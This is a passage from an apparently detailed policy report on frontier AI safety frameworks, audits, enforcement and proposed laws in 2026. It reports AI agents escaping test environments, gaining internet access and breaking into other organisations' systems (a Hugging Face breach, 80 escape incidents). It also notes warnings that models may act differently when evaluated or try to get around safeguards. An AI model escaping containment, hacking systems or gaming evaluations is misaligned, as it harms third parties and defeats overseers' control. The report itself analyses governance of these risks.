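Little changed immediately. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. The policy's plans for this stage include using AI to look for insider threats from both employees and the models themselves, but they do not require Anthropic to reach a fixed level of protection before continuing.

The determination also shows a gap in the policy, because outside review can become compulsory only once a Risk Report covers a model that has itself crossed this threshold. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold on the basis of an expectation, but none of its models has crossed it, the company could argue that the duty has not begun. A drafter could avoid this problem by tying the duty to the determination instead of to a particular model.

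Anthropic still deserves some credit for how it handled this. Karnofsky had expected staff to be more honest about risk if crossing a threshold did not force the company to stop. Nine months later, Anthropic declared a crossing in a doubtful case without waiting for proof. That is some evidence for his view, but it is not very strong, because a company selling shares has separate legal reasons to tell investors about a risk like this.

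### Who held back, and whether they had to

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It kept larger runs for future versions of Astra on hold until it had set higher safety requirements for them. It also voluntarily told the White House that it was delaying Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

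On 20 September another model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later account. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027. He said that Anthropic had raised the standards it had to meet before training, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reported that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems.

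Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into making later models more capable. If it trained such a model every three months, the restriction would apply about 15% of the time. Research would slow by less than that, because Anthropic could keep using the previous model.

| Step | What the developer's own framework required |
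|---|---|
| OpenAI stops research runs after the breach | No stop; at most a review of its safeguards |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks | No pause, but extra safeguards during development for a model it forecast would become Critical |
| OpenAI holds back larger runs for future versions of Astra | The same |
| OpenAI limits access to Astra's hacking abilities | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk; OpenAI chose limited access as one of them |
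| OpenAI halts training and testing for 11 days | Sufficient safeguards during development if the models were at the Critical level, otherwise at most a review |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | No release of a High or Critical model until its safeguards are sufficient, as judged by OpenAI |
| Anthropic delays pre-training until January | Probably nothing |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | Nothing |

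Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay probably did not apply. It had no clear evidence of a significant lead, and after the summer's incidents few people would have claimed that all its competitors could argue convincingly that their models were safe.

The companies therefore held back more often than their frameworks required. That counts against the view that voluntary restraint is only for show, since OpenAI reported great cost and delay to its research. It also means the frameworks were a poor guide to what careful developers were doing by the autumn. A court looking for industry custom would find pauses, monitored tests and isolated training systems, much of it described in blog posts.

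The companies also had discretion over when to resume. OpenAI set the requirements for restarting its large run, judged that it had met them and restarted. It has since cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A company that was put at a disadvantage by pausing while its rivals continued may be reluctant to pause again.

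### The revision OpenAI has not published

On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring its new safeguards together. It had apparently not published the revision by late November. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include new guidance on how its models should behave and a system for stopping AI workloads, but no new framework.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says the company is working on a framework to codify such practices. The 2025 framework calls for reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, but mainly before deployment.

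One of OpenAI's new rules would be well worth codifying. If the company's monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, and a regulator could check compliance from the logs.

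But a company can drop a practice more quietly if it is described in a blog post rather than in its framework. SB 53 enforces only the framework, so it would probably not stop OpenAI from returning to unmonitored tests if the monitoring requirement appears only in a post.

It is unclear which document a regulator would enforce. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is separate from the Preparedness Framework and has its own procedure for changes. It has risk tiers for the four risks in the EU's Code and a procedure for "critical safety incidents", the term California uses. If this is the document OpenAI offers regulators, promises in a revised Preparedness Framework would legally bind the company only if they also appear there.

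## 2026: audits, regulators and disclosure law

In 2026, outsiders gained several new ways to check whether a developer follows its framework. Illinois passed the first American law requiring independent audits, the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI. Most of these checks concern whether a company did what it said it would do, and very few concern whether that was enough.

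### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July. The act copies most of California's SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk and the ten subjects a framework must cover, but adds an audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an audit.

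From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the section of the law on frameworks. That section requires the developer to publish a framework and comply with it, to publish transparency reports, and to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied"
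- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have the power to do their jobs
- the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed, and any conflicts of interest

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get a redacted copy. The Act does not require developers to give officials the unredacted report. However, its drafters apparently expected officials to hold some unredacted reports, because the Act exempts those from freedom-of-information requests.

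The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day, so auditors will have little compliance to check at first. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The public may not see a report until late 2028 or 2029.

### Following a plan and having a good one

Suppose that Northlake, the invented company from earlier sections, promises one round of red-teaming before each release and filters on every conversation. An auditor can check contracts and records to see whether the red-teaming took place, and a random sample of conversations to see whether the filters were running. If 1% of conversations had bypassed the filters, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300).

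This kind of check could have caught the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters, which did not run on its contractors' chats for almost a year. But an auditor would have found the gap only by sampling from all of Anthropic's traffic. If the company had supplied only a list of customer conversations, a sample of any size would have missed it.

The auditor does not have to decide whether one round of red-teaming is enough, and can report that Northlake complied even if every expert would have wanted three. The assessment of internal controls lets the auditor make some criticisms, for example if the safety officer cannot delay a release. But it covers how Northlake carries out its plan, not whether the plan is any good.

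Vague promises blur this distinction. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An auditor could judge independently what is sufficient, or could just confirm that OpenAI's leadership had considered the question and approved the safeguards. A representative of TechNet, an industry group, objected to the first approach, telling an Illinois committee that the bill would have private firms make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CNHI, a newspaper publisher. A cautious auditor will probably choose the second approach, because it is much easier to defend.

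Financial audits suggest a middle course. In *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, published in The Korea Times, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires managers to assess whether their controls over financial reporting are effective, and many public companies must have an auditor verify the assessment. Zhang wants similar rules for critical AI safety controls. Checking whether a control works is more demanding than checking whether it exists. But accountants can compare a company's books with its bank statements, while an auditor of a bioweapons filter has no equivalent record of how many attackers got through.

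### Finding an independent auditor

Few organisations are qualified to do this work. Latham & Watkins expect financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires. An early version of the bill specified so little about qualifications that the state senator John Curran saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then added competence requirements, partly on the advice of Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency.

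Under the Illinois law, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their accountants, so an auditor who wants the job again next year has a reason to be lenient.

An evaluator can also depend on a developer without owning any of its shares. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reproduced on a state senator's website. METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. This doesn't mean that METR's findings were wrong, and they embarrassed OpenAI. But a smaller organisation that relied on a gift of that size would find it hard to offend the donor, and it would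 have to consider whether the model's analysis might misrepresent what related models had done.

According to Zhang, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each plan to invest about $1 billion over five years to expand the supply of independent assessments. The investment may ease the shortage, but Accenture would have trouble presenting itself as an independent auditor of Anthropic.

### California's voluntary scheme

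On 9 September Governor Newsom approved two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, neither of which requires a developer to have an audit.

SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria and the procedures for suspending an organisation that lacks independence or misrepresents its work. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to hire one. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework".

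An earlier draft of SB 813 might have created a safe harbour by protecting developers of certified models from liability in civil lawsuits, according to an automated summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, but no such protection survived. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The vetoed SB 1047 used nearly the same wording for the quality of a developer's safety protocol.

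This helps careful developers a little. If a hospital sued Northlake over a computer worm, Northlake could show the jury that it had volunteered for an audit, and the hospital could then present the auditor's criticisms. Under SB 813, failing to meet a recognised standard does not by itself create liability either, so the jury would still have to decide what reasonable care required.

The legislature also narrowed what an audit covers. A draft described by the California State Assembly would have included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Under the final law, a covered audit assesses the internal controls "necessary for compliance with state law". This brings California closer to the Illinois approach, although its working groups may still identify more demanding standards.

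AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may perform covered audits. Auditors may not have any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This rule is broader than the Illinois rule on financial interests and might well cover large gifts of computing power. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

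The enacted version is weaker in one respect than an earlier draft, which barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. Auditors are now barred from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job at the company a few days later.

### Reviewers whom companies invite in

Developers have also voluntarily allowed outside reviews, which in some ways go deeper than the audits that Illinois will require. For example, METR's review of Anthropic's August Risk Report challenged the company's reasoning, while an auditor who only checked compliance could have reported only that Anthropic published it on time.

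Anthropic has since given a team of six outside researchers the same access to its internal systems and safety practices as its employees, according to Zhang. These embedded evaluators could learn things that nobody thought to put in a report, for example by asking an engineer which systems the company's monitoring leaves out.

Such arrangements are weak because the company can set the terms. Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish, and no law requires Anthropic to keep the six researchers or to let them publish what they find. Illinois auditors, by contrast, will have a legal right to the materials they need and a duty to report material deviations. Ideally, a developer would face both kinds of scrutiny, with a statute guaranteeing access and reviewers free to say that its plan is bad.

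### What the European Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. For models that were already on the market in August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can start by asking a developer for documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline, and it can fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers. A company that signed the EU's Code of Practice has already given officials its full framework and a report on each of its most capable models, so the Commission can make specific requests. If Northlake reported a trial in which novices scored 51% with the model, the Commission can ask for the grading sheets.

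If the documents do not show whether the company has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can demand access to the model through the company's programming interface, or access to the source code, and can appoint independent experts to test it. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Article 93 then lets the Commission require safeguards, or restrict or recall the model.

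Article 93 also lets the Commission directly turn a company's own promise into a legal duty. Before ordering anything, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk in a particular way, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The company still writes the promise, but the Commission decides whether it is good enough, and the company cannot amend it alone once it is binding.

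These powers address adequacy as well as compliance, which neither SB 53 nor the Illinois audit really does. They also give the Commission considerable discretion. The Act does not require it to test any particular model, so a developer might go years without an inspection.

### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, a rating that calls for safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before the release.

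OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In GPT-5.3-Codex's safety report, OpenAI had interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

The dispute suggests that such cases may be hard to decide, because a duty to comply with a framework is only as clear as the framework, and the company wrote both the unclear rule and the explanation of it. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule. A judge might hesitate to fine a company for choosing one of two plausible readings. If so, careless drafting would help the company more than careful drafting. A legislature could fix this by requiring ambiguities to be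 read in favour of the stronger safeguard.

The Hugging Face breach led to much more serious action:

- On 4 August, in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI that it posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm" and that they intended to take "decisive action".
- In September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).
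- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was meanwhile investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers over possible dangers to consumers, a senior official told the news agency in Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.
- On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes two claims, public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, both based on law much older than SB 53. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, and he counts 80 known incidents in all.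 OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

None of this establishes that OpenAI broke SB 53. A subpoena only compels a company to provide information (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*), and OpenAI disputes the lawsuit.

There are good reasons a prosecutor might prefer the older laws here. OpenAI's framework did not clearly cover a test, so proving that the company broke it would have been hard. Nobody died or was hurt, so the attack probably did not count as a critical safety incident that OpenAI had to report. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, of up to $1 million per violation, while under the Unfair Competition Law a court can also order a company to change its practices. The penalty under that law is up to $2,500 per violation, but if a court counted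 100,000 readings of a misleading safety page as separate violations, the maximum would be $250 million.

Florida is trying a similar approach. Its attorney general sued OpenAI under the state's law against deceptive and unfair practices and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The state later asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless third parties oversee it. If a judge granted the injunction, it would impose a stricter requirement than any in the three states' frontier AI laws.

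The Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, by Ziosi and her co-authors, calls the law's approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. So far, the attorney general has done the most serious checking in California, using general powers of investigation. Enforcement also depends on whom the attorney general can hire. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported plans to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

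According to the Carnegie report, California still has to decide, among other things, which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI could not have relied on an ambiguity if California had required frameworks to state exactly which rating triggers which safeguard.

### A separate document for regulators

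Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second framework to satisfy these laws. Anthropic published its frontier compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. OpenAI designed it to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring on Mondaq.

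The companies have a reasonable argument for this. A voluntary policy can be more ambitious and experimental if missing a goal does not lead to a fine. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, for example, contains goals that the company said it might miss. If every sentence were enforceable, its lawyers would probably have removed the difficult goals. A compliance document can also cover subjects that the company has dropped from its own policy. Anthropic's covers cyberattacks, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has left out since February 2026.

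The risk is that companies will make weaker promises in the enforceable document than in their voluntary policies. This matters most for internal deployment, because the public cannot see how a company uses its own models. Anthropic's voluntary policy covers internal deployment through its Risk Reports, and OpenAI's requires protections before large-scale internal use of certain models. But the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, says that Anthropic's compliance framework has "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Amodei defended the framework, saying that the company needs flexibility.

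If Calvin is right, California can do very little about how Anthropic uses its models internally, because the company has made no promise about that use that it could break.

A prosecutor could make two replies, the first being that a company cannot choose which of its documents is the framework. The Illinois Act and SB 53 both define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both fit that definition. The companies would answer that the law requires each of them to publish *a* framework and comply with it, and that they have said which document that is. The companies' reading is probably the more natural one, but courts do not have to accept it.

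The other reply is stronger. Both laws ban misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and the ban is not limited to one document. If OpenAI falsely says it follows its Preparedness Framework, that statement could violate the law even if the Frontier Governance Framework is the only one it must obey. The state would have to show that the statement was material, and the exemption for reasonable, good-faith statements could still protect the company.

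### Misleading consumers

Laws against deception are much older than frontier AI and apply to any public promise, including a voluntary one. A company can break these laws by overstating its safeguards, even if they are good, but not by having very poor safeguards that it describes accurately.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC presumes that express claims are material. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. But only the FTC can enforce section 5, and a first violation usually leads to an order rather than a fine. Companies that break such an order can face large fines, as Facebook did in 2019 when it paid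 $5 billion for violating an earlier order about privacy.

The FTC has often used section 5 against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and the same reasoning could apply to a safety framework. Materiality would be harder to prove, because someone who pays for a chatbot to help with emails probably cares whether the company reads them but may not care how it protects its model weights. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its systems would be more likely to care.

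California's claim against OpenAI is partly of this kind. According to CBS News, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight. To prove fraudulent practices under the Unfair Competition Law, he needs to show that such statements were likely to deceive the public. A private plaintiff would also need to show that they lost money or property by relying on the statements.

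OpenAI might argue that its statements about safety contributed to a public debate, and that the First Amendment therefore protects them more strongly than advertising. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had answered criticism of conditions in its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters, which the court treated as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to protect its sales. A framework that describes how a company tests its own products looks fairly similar to those statements, unlike a prediction about the future of AI.

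### Misleading investors

Anthropic's planned share sale subjects the company to stricter rules. Before the sale, it must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus for investors. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable for any material falsehood or misleading omission in that document, even if it was an honest mistake. A claim under Rule 10b-5, which covers statements made anywhere, requires much more proof.

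| Who can sue | What they must prove | What they can win |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, under section 5 | A material claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers | An order, with fines if the company breaks it |
| California's attorney general, under the Unfair Competition Law | A statement likely to deceive the public | An order, and up to $2,500 per violation |
| A buyer of shares, under Rule 10b-5 | A material falsehood, made knowingly or very recklessly, that the buyer relied on and that caused a loss | Damages |
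| A buyer of shares from the offering, under section 11 | A material falsehood or misleading omission in the registration statement | Damages, based on no more than the offering price |

Suppose Northlake sells 100 million shares at $100 each, and its prospectus states that it monitors all its AI agents. A few months later a newspaper reports that a third of them ran without monitoring, and the price falls to $80. Northlake can reduce the damages by proving that part of the fall had another cause. If it shows that $12 of the $20 came from a general decline in technology shares, it owes $8 a share, or $800 million if everyone who bought in the offering still holds their shares and files a claim. Under SB 53, the largest fine for a single breach of its framework would be $1 million.

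This gives a listed company a strong reason to describe its safeguards accurately. It may not give the company a reason to improve them, because a blunt warning also satisfies the law. Zhang writes that Anthropic's prospectus shows how hard it is to supervise AI agents. Claude may behave differently when it detects an evaluation, try to get around safeguards, or take actions that human reviewers cannot assess in time. An investor who has read these warnings cannot easily complain later that Anthropic hid the problem.

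Even a warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2023, a federal appeals court allowed part of a lawsuit against Facebook to proceed because the company had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it allegedly knew that they already had. Anthropic has publicly reported four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems, so it is in a better position than a company that warned such break-ins might happen without disclosing that they already had.

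#### Opinions and forecasts

Much of what developers write about safety is opinion, such as a finding that the risk is "low". In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not false under section 11 of the Securities Act just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still be misleading if the company omits facts that a reasonable investor would want to know about how it formed the opinion. A claim that "our models pose a low risk" could therefore be misleading if the company had not tested its strongest model or had ignored disagreement from its own experts.

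Anthropic's statement in the prospectus that it had met its automated research threshold depends on what it expects from future models. A 1995 law protects many company forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in initial public offerings. Even in those offerings, courts are reluctant to hold companies liable for forecasts that come with specific warnings. An investor would probably have to show that Anthropic did not believe the forecast or had left out something important about its basis. The system card for Mythos 5.2 is consistent with the prospectus, so it does not show either.

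#### Specific and aspirational promises

A claimant must also point to a statement specific enough to be false. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after violating the company's ethics code. The court found that such codes are "inherently aspirational" and do not promise that everyone will follow them. A developer would probably make the same argument about a pledge to "lead the industry" in safety.

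Specific claims about safety systems are riskier. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, investors alleged that BP had praised its new safety management system without making clear that the system did not cover contractor-owned rigs like Deepwater Horizon. A federal court in Texas let part of the case go ahead. An AI company could make the same mistake by advertising its monitoring without mentioning that it switches the monitoring off during tests.

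Companies can respond by making their frameworks vaguer, as they might under negligence law. Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois Act requires a company's statements on the ten subjects to be specific enough that they could turn out to be false.

### "We may amend this policy"

Every framework in METR's 2025 comparison has a clause providing for its own revision. Such a clause weakens some claims but not others. Suppose Northlake promises two rounds of red-teaming before each release and reserves the right to amend its policy.

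- In March it publishes an amendment that reduces the promise to one round, and in April it releases a model after one round. Nobody who read the policy in April was misled, and a customer who had relied on the old version knew that it could change.
- It releases the model after one round in April and amends the policy in May. In April the published policy was false, and the later amendment does not make it true.
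- It never intended to do two rounds. The promise misrepresented Northlake's plans from the day it appeared, whatever the clause allowed.

The second case matters under SB 53 because a developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework. If it changes its practice on the first day but doesn't update its website until the last, its published safety policy is wrong for a month. SB 53 might allow that delay, but consumer and securities law have no such grace period.

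An amendment clause also does not let a company change its earlier promises retroactively. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, promised customers that it would not share their personal information without their consent. It then changed its privacy policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. In 2004 the FTC charged that applying the new policy to those customers was unfair, and the company settled. By analogy, a developer that attracted business customers by promising strict safeguards might have to warn them before removing the safeguards from a service they had already paid for.

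Anthropic's changes to its policy mostly resemble the first case. It announced both the exclusion of certain insiders and the end of its commitment to pause, so someone who buys its shares now cannot claim to have relied on the older versions.

The victims of a catastrophe are the least likely to benefit from any of these laws. A hospital that loses its records to a worm has probably never read Northlake's policy, bought its shares or subscribed to its model, so it could not claim that a broken promise had misled it. It would have to sue for negligence, where the promise is only evidence of what a careful company would have done.

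## Autumn 2026: proposals for binding national duties

After the summer's security incidents, members of Congress, Anthropic and a committee of British MPs proposed stronger safety rules. None of the proposals had become law by early December. Under a frontier safety framework, the company itself decides when its model is dangerous and when its safeguards are good enough. The proposals differ mainly in how much of that judgement they would give to someone else.

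### The voluntary alternative

The Trump administration prefers to leave AI safety to the companies. In September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord leaves room for later regulation but relies largely on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

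Government testing is voluntary too. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a framework that lets developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The White House finished the testing framework by the beginning of August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies don't have to release the results or disclose whether they took part, so the public cannot tell what standard a model has met.

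According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public is at risk if even one company goes back on its voluntary commitments. Under the accord, an auditor can tell a company that its safeguards are poor, but nobody has the power to make the company improve them.

### Who would set the thresholds

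*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November document that names no author or sponsor, would no longer let companies set their own thresholds. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to define and publish hazard levels for AI, along with the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents.

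The document is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and on the biosafety levels for laboratories, which also inspired Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Unlike in Anthropic's system, officials would write both the levels and the safeguards.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a similar proposal on 7 October. It consists of six principles for both legislation and executive action (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). NIST would write the standards, which would cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and agents that escape from secure test environments (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

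On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. According to Mathur, the last would stop companies from training or deploying models that cross specified capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. This would make the if-then commitment a legal requirement. Anthropic had withdrawn its own version in February because its rivals might not stop, but a law would also bind its American rivals.

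Anthropic had proposed much milder rules in a draft bill it shared with members of Congress. Politico obtained the confidential text in October (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026)). Under the bill, developers would publish their own safety plans, much as they do under California's SB 53. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model created a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

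SB 53 uses the same two numbers to determine which dangers a company has to plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to set what the government has to show before it can act. The draft's test specifies how much harm a risk must involve, but not how likely that harm must be. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping to kill 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths would be 10, and a judge would have to decide whether that counted as a risk of more than 50 deaths.

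### Who would judge the safeguards

The blogger Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's draft a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in July. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess companies' practices and responses to risks. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that did not comply could face civil or criminal penalties (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)).

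Anthropic's draft also relies on outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk of the listed kinds within 72 hours. But Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and the draft would bar every other agency from suspending it. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. On 20 October, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic had promised to revise the bill.

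Under Cantwell's proposal, auditors would check before release that a model met federal standards. This is a stronger check than the Illinois audit, which mainly covers whether a company followed its own plan. The unsigned framework would station federal examiners inside the companies, as bank regulators do, with full access to facilities and models. Amodei would have agencies or licensed third parties test models, and would let regulators block any model whose risks they found unacceptable.

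Executives at Northlake, the invented company from earlier sections, decided that an isolated network protected the weights of its model Heron 2 as well as a proper security fix would have. If SB 53 covered Northlake, that decision would stand as long as the company's framework allowed it. Under the proposed national duties, a federal examiner could disagree with the decision before the model went on sale.

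### A duty to prove reasonable care

The proposal closest to an ordinary duty of care was a bill that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing privately in September. It would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

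Under the bill, a developer would have to show that it was careful before anyone got hurt. This is closer to British workplace law than to negligence, where the victim has to prove carelessness after the harm. A company asked for proof would presumably hand over its safety framework and test results. Unless the bill told the secretary what else to consider, the company's own framework would again determine much of what the duty required, although a public official would decide whether it was enough.

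### Training and internal use

Company frameworks have often been vague about models that are never released, and several of the new plans address them directly. Amodei would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help with research on its successors.

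That limit is much tighter than the 14 days Anthropic is trying. If a company trained such a model every three months, its newest model would be off limits for this research between 66% and 99% of the time, and the company would have to use its previous generation instead.

The table compares the plans on four points. The last column matters most, because a duty to assess or test is worth little if nobody can act on the result.

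| | Who defines the danger | Who judges the safeguards | Training and internal use | If a developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Government testers and independent auditors | Standards cover agents that escape from tests | Legal accountability for foreseeable harm |
| Unsigned framework | Federal agencies | Federal examiners inside the company | Examiners review safeguards as the company builds the model | Liability and penalties, set out only for defence AI |
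| Amodei's principles | Thresholds under federal law | Agencies or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | Risk assessment before either | Government can block training, internal use or release |
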